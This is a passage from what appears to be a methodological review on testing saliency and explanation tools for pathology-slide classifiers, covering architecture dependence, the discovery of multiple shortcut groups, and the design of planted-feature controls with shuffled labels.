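How well an explanation tool works also depends on the model's architecture. Grad-CAM passed the test with random weights on both networks that Chapagai and colleagues trained, yet its maps for the transformer were spread almost evenly across the image. Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues found that the most faithful tool for slides depended on the type of MIL model. Cell-culture studies often use a convolutional network on whole images, so passing a control there is weak evidence that a tool will work on a transformer that combines thousands of patches.

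Patients' slides may also contain several shortcuts at once, whereas most controls contain one. Achara, Manickam and colleagues (2026), in *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups*, looked for multiple shortcuts in five image collections, including lymph-node tissue from Camelyon17. They compared the examined network's heatmaps with those of two other networks. One predicts a suspected attribute, and the other predicts the real label after training on data in which the attribute is roughly balanced. The method then subtracts what the balanced network explains. If the examined network's heatmap still resembles the attribute network's, the shared regions may contain a shortcut.

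The team then grouped the images by these regions and found several distinct patterns within each collection, with different error rates. A single map averaged over all the images would have hidden these patterns. For example, if ink appears on 5% of the slides, it will leave only a faint trace in the average, even if the heatmaps always find it. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) points out that individual heatmaps may not show a shortcut in every image, even if the model uses it consistently. The grouping method avoids both problems, but someone has to name the suspected attribute first, so it cannot find shortcuts that no one suspects.

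### Making the control resemble the case

Building the control from patients' slides can reduce most of these differences. Experimenters could shuffle the labels among the patients and then plant a feature that predicts the shuffled labels, as Zhou and colleagues did with photographs of birds. The control can then use the same scanner, encoder and type of MIL model as the real task, and its slides will have the same mixture of tissues.

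The planted feature should resemble the suspected one. Experimenters could imitate a stain shortcut by darkening every patch of the positive slides. They could imitate a rare type of cell by replacing 2% of the patches in the positive slides with real patches of that cell type from other patients. The negative slides should then get replacement patches from the same donors, but without that type of cell. Otherwise the network could tell the positive slides from the negative ones by the donors' stain.

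Shuffling all the labels leaves the network with only one cue, the planted feature. Keeping some of the true labels lets it also learn from the real disease, which is closer to the situation in a hospital. But this makes the right explanation less certain, because the network can combine the cues in many ways. Before grading the tool, the experimenters would have to measure how much the network uses each cue by adding and removing the planted feature. It makes sense to start with fully shuffled labels and try partly shuffled ones only if the tool passes.

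Training 59 controls is manageable when the encoder is fixed, because each control requires training only the small network that combines the patches. But controls that share an encoder and a set of slides are not independent, so 59 of them provide weaker evidence than the calculation assumes. Varying the planted feature, the encoder and the hospital would be better. Even then, the error rate would apply only to the kinds of feature the experimenters thought to plant, and the real model's shortcut may be of another kind.
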